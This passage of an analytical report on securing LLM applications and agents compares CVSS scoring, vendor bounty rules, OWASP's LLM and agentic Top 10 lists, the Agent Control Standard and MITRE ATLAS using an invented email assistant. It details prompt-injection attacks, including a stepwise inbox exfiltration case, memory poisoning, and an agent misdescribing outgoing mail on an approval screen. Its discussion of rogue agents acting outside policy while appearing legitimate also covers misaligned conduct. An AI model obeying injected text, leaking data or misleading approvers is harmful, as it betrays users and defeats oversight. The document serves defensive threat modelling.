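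Scope depends on where the scorer draws the trust boundaries. If the assistant, the inbox and the document store form one system under one set of permissions, the leak stays inside that system. If the document store has its own access rules, the leak crosses into another system and the scope changes. The table shows the score for the stolen contract under different assumptions.

| Attack complexity | User interaction | Scope | Score | Severity |
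|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Changed | 8.6 | High |
| Low | None | Unchanged | 7.5 | High |
| Low | Required | Unchanged | 6.5 | Medium |
| High | None | Unchanged | 5.9 | Medium |
| High | Required | Unchanged | 5.3 | Medium |

The attacker gets the same contract in every row. A company that fixes high-severity flaws within a week and medium ones within a quarter would fix the same leak on different schedules, depending on who scored it.

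Microsoft and the NVD scored EchoLeak differently, although they agreed on all four exploitability metrics. Microsoft set the scope to changed and recorded a low loss of integrity, which gives 9.3. The NVD left the scope unchanged and recorded no loss of integrity, which gives 7.5, according to the copy in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*. Changing the scope alone would raise the NVD's score to 8.6, and adding the low loss of integrity would raise it to 9.3. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists a later information disclosure flaw in Copilot at 7.5 with the scope unchanged, although Microsoft rated its severity as critical. The difference in EchoLeak's scores mattered little to customers, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and they had nothing to install.

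Differences in severity ratings matter more for software that customers update themselves. Until June 2026, some versions of Anthropic's Claude Code automatically approved requests to any page on a popular model-sharing site, including pages that attackers controlled and could use to extract data. GitLab rates the flaw 6.5, with user interaction required and no loss of integrity. WatchStack, a vulnerability tracker, rates it 9.1 under the same version of CVSS, with no user interaction required and a high loss of integrity. A customer who relied on GitLab could reasonably put off an update that a WatchStack user would treat as an emergency.

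Version 4.0 of CVSS removes one source of confusion by dropping scope and rating damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. It also replaces the formula with a lookup table built from expert judgements, and adds a metric for conditions that must already exist in the target. Scorers still have to interpret the metrics. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists the Claude Code flaw at 6.0 under this version. Amazon scored a November 2026 flaw in its coding product Kiro Web at 8.8 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0. The attack worked only in combination with certain models, a condition Amazon could record under the new metric.

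### Vendors' own severity rules

Some vendors have published their own rules for AI flaws, so researchers can predict a ruling before reporting. Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI systems to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework. The classification rates a prompt injection by its result. The flaw is critical if the attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user without the victim doing anything, and "important", one level lower, if the victim has to click. If the attacker can only influence the generated text, Microsoft treats the problem as a content issue and assesses it separately.

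Google's reward programme of October 2025 also looks mainly at results. It excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) on their own, but covers attacks that leak sensitive information or change a victim's account, with rewards of up to $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes one of Google's qualifying examples, an injection that makes the model summarise a victim's email and send the summary to the attacker. This makes the Gemini refusal more understandable, because Google pays for harm the model does itself rather than for misleading text that a person must then act on.

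Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses" and sends jailbreaks to a separate safety address. That division works badly for prompt injection, which starts as text in a prompt and may end in stolen data. This may be why Anthropic first misfiled Rehberger's report.

Vendors' rules differ on whether leaking a system prompt counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft puts it out of scope. According to TecnetOne, the engineer John Russell reported four issues in Copilot, including an injection that exposed the system prompt, and Microsoft said that none met its criteria. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which preceded the 2025 programme, counted such a leak only if the prompt contained sensitive information. But in November 2026 the security company VulnCheck assigned a CVE number to a reported flaw that let users make a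 chat assistant reveal its system prompt, and scored it 4.3 under CVSS version 3.1.

Suppose the email assistant forwards ten invoices to a stranger without anyone clicking anything. Under Microsoft's rules this would be critical, and it closely matches Google's example of a bug worth paying for. By the reasoning Anthropic applied to desktop extensions, the vendor might not be responsible, because the customer connected the inbox to the send-mail tool and let the assistant run unsupervised. GitHub might consider it a known limitation. Each position assumes a different threat model, and a buyer would usually learn which one its vendor holds only after something had gone wrong.

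### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to cover what CVSS leaves out. In *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, Huang presented version 0.5 as a complement to CVSS that adds measures for a system's autonomy, the manipulation of its goals, and weaknesses that arise when several agents work together. OWASP unveiled AIVSS at a conference in November 2025 and expected to release version 1.0 during 2026, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). AIVSS had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026.

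According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score with a score for the agent's own risk, a multiplier for the threat and a factor for the safeguards in place. The result should therefore reflect what an agent can do where it is deployed. An email assistant that sends messages freely should score higher than one that waits for an employee's approval, even if the same injection works on both.

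AIVSS is a sensible addition, but it inherits the disputed answers from the base score. Scorers also have to judge qualities such as autonomy, which gives them more chances to disagree. AIVSS cannot help when a vendor refuses a report, as Anthropic did with LayerX's, because the two companies disagreed about whose flaw it was before scoring could become an issue.

### Prompt injection in CVE and CWE

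The CVE programme has been working on that earlier question. It formed an AI working group in August 2024 to advise on which problems in AI systems are "CVE-able", according to Zafran. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive CVE numbers. In the group's view, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), most problems arise in applications built on models rather than in the models themselves. The board had not yet decided whether to issue the guidance as a white paper or a blog post, and its members wanted to distinguish more precisely between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit.

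Since then the programme has had to handle a flood of flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for its forum on the subject in July 2026. The CVE Program's notes (2026) describe duplicate reports, false positives and overworked maintainers, and report no clear consensus on how far to change the programme. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wants AI companies to take a larger part in the programme. That could speed up the numbering of AI flaws, but it would also give more authority to the companies whose products are in dispute.

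CWE already has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, which MITRE added in 2024 and last revised on 28 October 2026. The entry, which CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces, still has the status "incomplete". It covers software that builds prompts in which the model cannot tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. According to its guidance, the root cause of indirect injection may instead be that the developer trusted an untrustworthy source, so it may need a different entry.

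Microsoft has not used CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection, for EchoLeak. It first filed the flaw under command injection, and in February 2026 the record moved to the broader injection category. Only 32 CVE records cite CWE-1427, and at least one looks like a mistake. IBM's entry of 3 December 2026 describes an operating-system flaw in how a program calls a library, with no language model involved. A count of prompt injections based on CWE-1427 would therefore miss the best-known case and include an unrelated flaw.

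## OWASP's ranked lists of risks

Gaps in the vulnerability records became a practical problem in August 2026, when OWASP first used such records to help rank the risks of LLM applications. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks ten kinds of risk by importance and gives an explanation, example attacks and suggested safeguards for each. OWASP (2026) wrote it for developers, architects, security teams and heads of security. The list is mainly a taxonomy, so it helps answer the question "what can go wrong?" According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, security teams also use the list as a checklist to see whether a threat model or simulated attack has missed anything.

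### The ten risks in the 2026 edition

The table gives the 2026 order as SC Media reports it, the 2025 positions from Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, and an example of each risk in the invented email assistant.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A stranger's email makes it forward invoices |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | It quotes a salary file in a reply to a supplier |
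| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | It can send any file to anyone, though it mostly needs to write short replies |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The company installs a document-search component that an attacker has altered |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone plants false examples in the mail that the company uses for fine-tuning |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One request sets off hundreds of searches and model calls |
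| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | It misreads the supplier's price and accepts the order |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | An outsider learns the system prompt and the format for requesting the send-mail tool |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | An attacker plants a document that search then ranks above the real contract |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | A reply contains an image link that leaks data when a mail program loads it |

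Excessive agency rose because organisations now give models more to do. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces when OWASP wrote its first list, whereas agents with memory, tools and permissions are now normal. The email assistant would clearly have excessive agency if it could delete messages, read every employee's files and send mail without approval.

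Unbounded consumption rose even further, by four places. An attacker can now trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost, because a single request may lead to long reasoning, repeated model calls and queries to outside services. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that limiting the number of requests is therefore no longer enough. He recommends budgets for each user, caps on tool calls, and automatic cut-offs. These also help when an agent gets stuck in a loop without any attack.

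Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the entry to cover programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, explained that it fell because "everything above it got more urgent". A ranking only compares risks with one another, so a team can't tell from the fall whether this risk has grown or shrunk.

OWASP also renamed its 2025 entry "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure", which includes tool descriptions, developer instructions and company policies that software adds to the prompt. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP rates such leaks anywhere from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker can do with them. That is closer to Google's older rule on leaked system prompts than to Microsoft's. OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers can discover all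 of this hidden context, and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

### Three parts votes, one part incidents

Practitioners ranked the risks in earlier editions by judgement alone. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out. For the 2026 edition, his team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a category. The team found that 1,075 records, about 14%, had too little detail to sort, which left 6,639.

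The practitioner vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. OWASP kept the vote dominant so that one unusual year of incidents could not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. It considers a quarter enough for the incident data to move an entry noticeably when the data and the vote differ widely.

The practitioner vote and the incident data largely agreed on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The widest gap was for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incident count. Misinformation rose two places in the list, which Invicti thinks is probably too few. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on incidents alone.

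The example below shows how a 75/25 blend can still rank such an item first. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 100, and the blended score is 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

| Risk (invented scores) | Vote | Incidents | 75/25 blend | 50/50 blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 10 | 73.75 | 52.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Excessive agency | 62 | 65 | 62.75 | 63.5 |
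| Misinformation | 20 | 90 | 37.5 | 55 |

With these weights, a risk ranks above another if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in incidents. Prompt injection trails disclosure by 60 points in incidents, but it stays first because it leads by 25 in the vote, which is more than the 20 it needs. If the vote's weight were below about 71%, disclosure would overtake it, and with equal weights prompt injection would come fourth.

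Prompt injection presumably tops the list because it won the vote by a large margin and because OWASP gave the vote 75% of the weight. If OWASP had averaged positions instead of scores, prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, would have got 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If disclosure came second on both counts, it would have got 2 and topped the list. OWASP's weighting is reasonable, but it means that the incident data do not independently support the list's most prominent finding.

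### Why prompt injection is rare in the records

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count of recorded prompt injection incidents: "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, spending on defences keeps the count low, and the risk would soon be visible if the spending stopped. Invicti goes further and tells its readers that low counts mean the defences are working.

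This may well be true of the best-defended companies, but the UK government's survey suggests that they are a minority. If strong defences explain the low count, the weakly defended majority should be suffering many successful attacks. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. Safeguards outside the model could still be stopping attacks, but his remark makes it harder to treat the low count as a sign that defences are working.

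A rival explanation is that vulnerability databases don't record these attacks well. They were built for flaws in software products, where a record can name a product, a faulty version and a fix. An injection that succeeds against one company's own email assistant may have none of these. Records are incomplete even for widely sold products. For example, none of the three vendors whose coding agents Aonan Guan attacked issued a CVE number for the attack. OWASP's classifiers could in principle recognise an injection filed under the wrong category, as Microsoft filed EchoLeak, but they couldn't count one that nobody had recorded.

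The sorting itself might also affect the counts. An email that makes an assistant leak invoices is a prompt injection by its cause and a disclosure of sensitive information by its result. A classifier that assigned only one label and favoured results over causes would put many injections in other categories. That would inflate the count for disclosure, and so exaggerate how well the vote and the data agree on that category.

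Misinformation could be subject to the opposite bias. People misled by a chatbot often realise it and can complain in public, and a database of AI harms exists to collect such complaints, whereas a company may never find out that its assistant has forwarded invoices to a stranger.

Better data could separate these explanations:

- **Attempts as well as successes.** Companies could report how many injections they blocked and how many got through. If OWASP is right, well-defended companies should see many attempts and few successes, and poorly defended ones should see far more successes.
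- **The share of known attacks that reach a database.** Google, Microsoft and Anthropic pay for reports of flaws, so they hold lists of confirmed injections. Suppose, to invent a figure, that they pooled 200 of these. If 180 appeared among OWASP's records, the databases would be doing their job. If only 12 did, the low count would reveal very little about how often injection succeeds.
- **A second sorting.** People could label a sample of the 6,639 incidents by hand, once by cause and once by result, and see how far prompt injection moves.

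Until someone collects such data, keeping prompt injection first is sensible because the case for it rests on how LLMs work. A low count from unsuitable records does little to weaken that case, nor is it evidence that anyone's defences are working.

### Using the list on the email assistant

Unlike STRIDE, the list has specific entries for both of the problems facing the company with the email assistant. The hostile email falls under prompt injection, which is ranked first, and the wrongly accepted price, which needs no attacker, falls under misinformation. The ranking is less useful because it is an average across everyone's systems. A company that never fine-tunes a model can do little about data poisoning beyond choosing its provider carefully and controlling who adds documents to its search. A company whose assistant accepts orders might rank misinformation first.

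OWASP's own diagram is a better guide to priorities than its numbered ranking. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes the diagram as three rings, with ways into the system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and harmful results at the centre. The amplifiers are excessive agency, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in document search, and improper output handling. They determine how much damage an attack does, though they usually don't start one. Attackers work inwards, but defenders should first decide which harmful result they most need to prevent, then work outwards from it.

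For the company, that result might be a confidential contract reaching a competitor. Working outwards from there, the company would first restrict the send-mail tool, then limit which files document search can reach, and finally try to filter incoming mail. This fits OWASP's advice to assume that attackers will sometimes manipulate the model and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when they do. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026) reports Wilson's own recommendations. The assistant should have read-only tools where possible and search files under the employee's own account. A separate policy check should stand between the model and anything it acts on, and a person should approve actions that are hard to reverse.

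Eric reviewed the safeguards for all ten risks and found that six depend mainly on the same few measures: minimal permissions, authorisation checks outside the model, and checks on output before anything uses it. Of the other four, supply-chain risk and poisoning require checks on where components and data came from, unbounded consumption requires spending limits, and misinformation requires someone or something to verify the answer. The company therefore has fewer than ten separate jobs to do.

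Larry Maccherone of Lumenize disagrees with the emphasis on restricting agents. He told ReversingLabs that an agent needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses, and that nobody can approve behaviour in advance when the agent generates it anew on each run. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. This approach is much more attractive for mistakes that a company can undo, such as filing a message in the wrong folder, than for those it cannot, such as sending out a contract by mistake.

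The list also can't replace the diagram. An arrow from the inbox to the prompt-assembly code shows a team where the first entry, prompt injection, applies. Without that arrow, the team might buy a filter for the chat window, mark prompt injection as handled, and leave the inbox unprotected.

### The separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that has tools and memory and can affect other systems. The first entry on the agentic list is agent goal hijack. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) explains that in this attack, an attacker redirects an agent through untrusted content such as documents, emails or tool output. Later entries include cascading failures,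 where one bad decision spreads through connected agents, and rogue agents, which operate outside policy while appearing legitimate.

CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes the LLM list as covering what a model says and the agentic list as covering what a system does. This isn't quite right, because excessive agency, which is third on the LLM list, is about actions. The email assistant doesn't fit either description alone, because it is a component in the company's software but also has a memory and can send mail.

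The two lists therefore overlap a good deal. A stranger's email that makes the assistant forward invoices is prompt injection on one and goal hijack on the other, so two analysts could record the same attack under different names and both be following OWASP correctly. In Zenity's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the person who led the work on goal hijack describes it as attackers' real aim when they use prompt injection.

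But the agentic list adds an entry that the company needs, covering a risk that a team using only the LLM list could easily miss. The entry, human-agent trust exploitation, concerns an agent that controls what a person sees when asked to approve an action. Suppose the company makes employees approve every outgoing message, as Wilson recommends. If the hostile email also gets the assistant to describe the message as "reply to supplier, March order", a busy employee will probably click yes. The approval screen ought to show the actual recipient and attachments, which ordinary code should take from the send-mail request rather than from the model's summary.

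### A standard for stopping an agent's actions

Neither list specifies how software should stop a forbidden action. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to specify this. According to Forkast, Zenity, which sells security for agents, developed the standard and launched it in May 2026 under an open-source licence. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

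OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes the hooks that an agent platform should offer and how safety policies can act through them. A hook is a point in the agent's loop where other code can inspect what is about to happen and intervene. In the email assistant, the model might ask to send a message with a contract attached. Before the tool ran, a hook would pass the request to the company's policy, which could block any attachment to an outside address unless an employee had approved it. The check would run in ordinary code, so a hostile email that fooled the model would not change the rule. Because the hooks are meant to be the same on every platform, the company could keep its policy if it switched.

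ACS standardises where a rule takes effect, but the company needs a threat model to decide what the rule should be. A policy that blocked attachments but let the assistant paste the contract's text into the message would comply with the standard without protecting the contract.

Microsoft already has a competing proposal with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification (ACS), with a portable file that defines when and how to evaluate policies during an agent's run. Forkast reports that OWASP, NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation are writing rules for agents without formal coordination, and it expects their work to converge. That could happen, since some of it covers different layers, but a buyer who asks a supplier for "ACS support" today would have to say which ACS they mean.

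The leaders of the 2026 LLM list also have commercial ties. Wilson, who led it with Rock Lambros, is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and Lambros is director of AI standards at Zenity. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* names Lambros as one of two people coordinating ACS, together with Zenity's technology chief. People who understand agents often work for companies that sell protection for them, and hundreds of others contributed to the list. The incident data also support ranking excessive agency highly. Still, the ranking depends mostly on votes, and it would be easier to trust if OWASP published a breakdown of the voters' employers.

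### What a crosswalk can and can't do

OWASP has tried to connect the many documents in circulation. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published in September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act and frameworks from NIST and ISO. An earlier version, the *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, connected three lists with 17 frameworks. An appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps its ten risks to nine frameworks and gives the version used of each.

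A crosswalk saves a lot of duplicated work. Suppose a customer asks the company how it handles the OWASP risks, and an auditor asks about an ISO standard. The company can look up excessive agency, find the related controls in the ISO document, and give both the same evidence about its approval step. It can also check for risks that have no matching control in the framework it follows. Without the crosswalk, each company would have to make these comparisons itself, and their results would probably differ.

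But a link between two entries shows only that they concern the same subject. A requirement to log every tool call and a requirement to approve outgoing mail both relate to excessive agency. Approval can stop the invoices from being sent, whereas the log helps the company find out afterwards. A company with only the log could truthfully claim a control for excessive agency.

The frameworks also serve different purposes. The nine in the LLM list's appendix include a catalogue of attack techniques, a guide to managing risk, and OWASP's own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The scoring system rates severity, so linking a risk to it doesn't give the company a safeguard.

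The links are also hard to keep correct. The 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks make 1,275 possible pairs, and the frameworks keep changing. After the crosswalk came out, MITRE revised its entry for prompt injection in late October and NIST published a new draft of its taxonomy in November. OWASP has trouble keeping even its own pages consistent. Eric found that on 12 August the project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, more than a week after the new edition had appeared elsewhere on the site.

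The number of documents is one cause of uneven practice. OWASP's *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications* lists eight parallel initiatives, from red teaming to data security. The same project released a maturity framework for agents in June 2026, and OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* appeared in November. The 384-page OWASP *AI Exchange* is a separate effort. A small company has time for perhaps one or two of these, though each has a reasonable purpose and a single document covering everything would be too long for most teams to use. If one team picks the LLM list and sets a spending limit, and another picks the agentic list and redesigns its approval screen, they can use the crosswalk to compare their controls afterwards, but not to find the threats to their own email assistants that they have overlooked.

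## MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of attack techniques

Studying attacks that have already worked on similar systems can reveal overlooked threats. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, collects such attacks in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a taxonomy of attack techniques with worked examples. Many of the newer examples involve agents much like the email assistant.

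### Tactics, techniques and case studies

MITRE arranges ATLAS as a matrix. Each column represents a *tactic*, an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. The column lists *techniques*, the methods for achieving that aim, some of which divide into sub-techniques. Every entry has a stable identifier, such as AML.T0051.001 for indirect prompt injection, so a test report, a supplier's questionnaire and OWASP's crosswalk can all refer to the same attack.

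ATLAS also contains mitigations, which are safeguards linked to the techniques they counter, and case studies, which describe an attack as a sequence of techniques. In September 2025 MITRE began grading the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

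### How much ATLAS shares with ATT&CK

ATLAS takes its design from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. MITRE (2021) launched ATLAS with 16 tactics and imported 14 of them from ATT&CK, along with several techniques. A security analyst who knows ATT&CK will recognise most of the tactics. One AI-specific tactic is "AI model access", which covers ways of getting input to a model.

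ATT&CK now also includes techniques aimed at AI systems. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents, among others, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). An analyst could now classify the hostile email to the company's assistant under either catalogue.

ATT&CK is still much larger. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks alone. It also lists 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics, which help defenders recognise a technique in their own logs. MITRE's published counts for ATLAS include no comparable detection material.

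### What MITRE added for agents

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0, June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| Later count by EC-Council | 16 | 170, probably with sub-techniques | | 35 | 57 |

The last row comes from EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives only 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 in November 2025, so the count of 170 almost certainly includes sub-techniques. Version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, so any count soon goes out of date.

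Most of the recent growth concerns language models and agents. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. These include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, finding out which tools it has, and using those tools to send data out. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a separate project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, had helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies by April 2026.

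MITRE can also now respond quickly to events. MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its owner's computer, on 9 February 2026. It covered four attacks that researchers had reported or demonstrated between 25 January and 3 February, and identified seven new techniques. One finding applies directly to the email assistant. OpenClaw stored web pages, the owner's commands and the output of third-party add-ons in the same memory, with no record of which to trust and no expiry date. If the company's assistant saves its notes in this way, it could retrieve a stranger's instruction weeks later and treat it as the employee's.

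### An attack on an inbox, step by step

The ATLAS case study closest to the email assistant is AML.CS0037, which PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio* reproduces. Zenity's researchers attacked a customer service agent that read incoming email. They had built it themselves in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelling it on an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built. The record has 14 steps, which use 12 techniques. In outline:

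1. **Reconnaissance.** The researchers looked for a support address on the organisation's website, then sent emails and checked whether the automatic replies seemed to come from an agent.
2. **Execution.** They sent an email with an instruction to reply to a different address. A reply arrived there, so they knew that the agent would follow a stranger's orders.
3. **Discovery.** Through further emails they learned that the agent could read a file of customer account owners and retrieve records from the customer database.
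4. **Collection.** They wrote a new instruction that used both sources, and the agent retrieved the whole file and every customer record.
5. **Exfiltration.** The agent sent the data out with its own tools.

The sequence is the most useful part of the record because it shows that the attackers needed several exchanges before they knew what to steal. An entry for prompt injection alone would suggest one hostile message and one theft. An alarm that went off whenever the assistant replied to an address other than the sender's could have caught them at the second stage. The steps do not show how many emails failed first, or where the agent's designers had drawn their trust boundaries. Like the attack on the three vendors' coding agents, this one has no linked CVE number.

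### What "observed" means

ATLAS is only partly a record of real attacks, though people often describe it as one. The inbox case was an exercise against a system that the attackers had built for the purpose. In its OpenClaw investigation, MITRE graded most techniques as "demonstrated" and only supply-chain compromise and sending data out through an agent's tools as "realized".

Exercises are still good evidence that an attack is possible, and sometimes they give early warning of similar attacks. *AI Red Teaming Case Study* (Torkura, 2025) describes another ATLAS entry, in which Zenity manipulated Microsoft 365 Copilot by email in August 2024. The email contained the attacker's bank details, written so that Copilot would find them when an employee looked up where to send a payment. Hidden instructions then made Copilot present the details with a reference that looked trustworthy. The entry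 was in ATLAS by May 2025, a month before Microsoft published EchoLeak, another attack by email on the same product. A team that had read the entry would have had good reason to treat every incoming message as hostile.

But ATLAS depends on what people have chosen to test and publish, so it cannot include an attack that nobody has tried. Zenity supplied both of these email cases and helped write the agent techniques. Attacks that interest security companies will probably enter the catalogue sooner than those that don't.

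### Building a threat model on ATLAS

An August 2026 opinion article in *Infosecurity Magazine* recommends ATLAS but warns that "taxonomy alone is insufficient". Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) is more positive. The consultancy has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, and it suggests using ATLAS to support threat modelling. The OpenClaw project's own threat model shows that these views are compatible.

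OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* groups 22 threats by ATLAS tactic. The tactics prompted its maintainers to consider each stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to impact. But the maintainers had to do the rest of the analysis themselves, drawing five trust boundaries, listing six data flows, and rating 13 threats by likelihood and impact. One boundary, which they could not have placed from a list of techniques alone, separates the agent from outside content such as emails and web pages. The first diagram of the email assistant lacked this boundary.

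Drawing the boundary doesn't enforce it, either. OpenClaw wraps outside content in markers and adds a security notice, but the model may not follow the notice. In their review of rented models, Zhou and colleagues place a similar boundary inside the prompt and note that current models cannot enforce it.

The OpenClaw document also shows how hard it is to use ATLAS well. It assigns all 22 threats to only nine ATLAS entries. It classifies running commands on the owner's machine as "erode AI model integrity", although an attacker can do this without affecting the model's integrity. It uses none of the agent techniques that MITRE added in September 2025, some of which appear in MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw. If the maintainers of a much-studied agent struggle with this, a company with one email assistant is unlikely to search 170 entries accurately. The company would do better to start with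 the two email case studies and look up only the techniques they cite.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's review

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that publishes security guidance. Staff from Google, Amazon, Cisco and other companies contributed to its review of existing frameworks, which exists in two versions. A long draft of CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, with the subtitle *Review of Frameworks and Identification of Gaps*, lists five gaps that recur across the frameworks:

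- threat models that include attack techniques specific to AI
- detailed steps for incident response and mitigation
- links to other cybersecurity frameworks
- weaknesses in the supply of data, code and models
- ways to establish a model's normal behaviour and notice when it changes.

The draft describes ATLAS as strong on attackers' methods, but says it does not help defenders prioritise safeguards and is hard for executives to follow. The draft also wrongly lists prompt injection as a tactic, whereas MITRE treats it as a technique for execution. The error is small, but it suggests that even specialists find the scheme hard to learn.

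CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), the shorter version that the coalition's board approved in July 2025, says more bluntly that ATLAS lacks the defensive playbooks that make ATT&CK useful in practice, and that teams lose time reconciling the terms of overlapping frameworks. The draft treats the missing "threat model for AI" largely as a need for more attack techniques, which would produce a longer taxonomy. The approved version instead calls for threat-modelling *methodologies*, and compares applying software methods to AI to using "a road map to navigate the ocean". This second diagnosis is more useful, because MITRE has since added dozens of techniques and the OpenClaw maintainers still had to do their own analysis.

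Both versions rest on the contributors' reading of the frameworks, and neither tests whether teams that use ATLAS build safer systems. The complaint about safeguards is also somewhat weaker than it was. When Torkura matched mitigations to the 14 techniques in the Copilot case, the mitigation for nine of them was "guardrails", a loose term for filters and rules around a model, and for indirect prompt injection it was only logging. By February 2026 MITRE recommended that agents restrict their tools when handling untrusted data, which would have blocked much of the inbox attack. But for three of the techniques in the OpenClaw investigation, including changes to the agent's own configuration, the mitigation was "still under investigation".

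The coalition has since worked on several of the gaps itself, partly by writing new frameworks, although the review had called for frameworks to converge. In November 2025 the coalition released a framework for responding to AI incidents and guidance on signing models so that users can detect tampering (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025). In January 2026 it released a guide to securing the Model Context Protocol, which includes threat models, according to CoSAI's *Security Guidance & Thought Leadership* (2026). These publications address particular problems or components. The closest to a general framework is the risk map from one of CoSAI's special interest groups, which covers identifying, analysing and mitigating security risks in AI systems.

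### ATLAS and STRIDE on the email assistant

Suppose the company now works through the relevant ATLAS techniques and compares the results with its earlier STRIDE pass.

| Tactic | ATLAS technique | In the email assistant | Did the STRIDE pass find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Discover AI agent configuration: tool definitions | A stranger's email gets it to reveal that it can search files and send mail | No |
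| Execution | LLM prompt injection: indirect | It follows an instruction in that email | Only if the analyst looked hard at the inbox |
| Persistence | AI agent context poisoning: memory | It saves the instruction as a note and obeys it in later sessions | Partly, as tampering with a note |
| Collection | Data from AI services: RAG databases | It searches the company's files for contracts | Partly, as disclosure to the wrong employee |
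| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | It emails a contract to the stranger | Only as a general risk of disclosure |

ATLAS does better on the hostile email. The STRIDE pass identified memory tampering and file disclosure as separate faults in separate boxes, whereas ATLAS connects them into one attack that the company can interrupt at several points.

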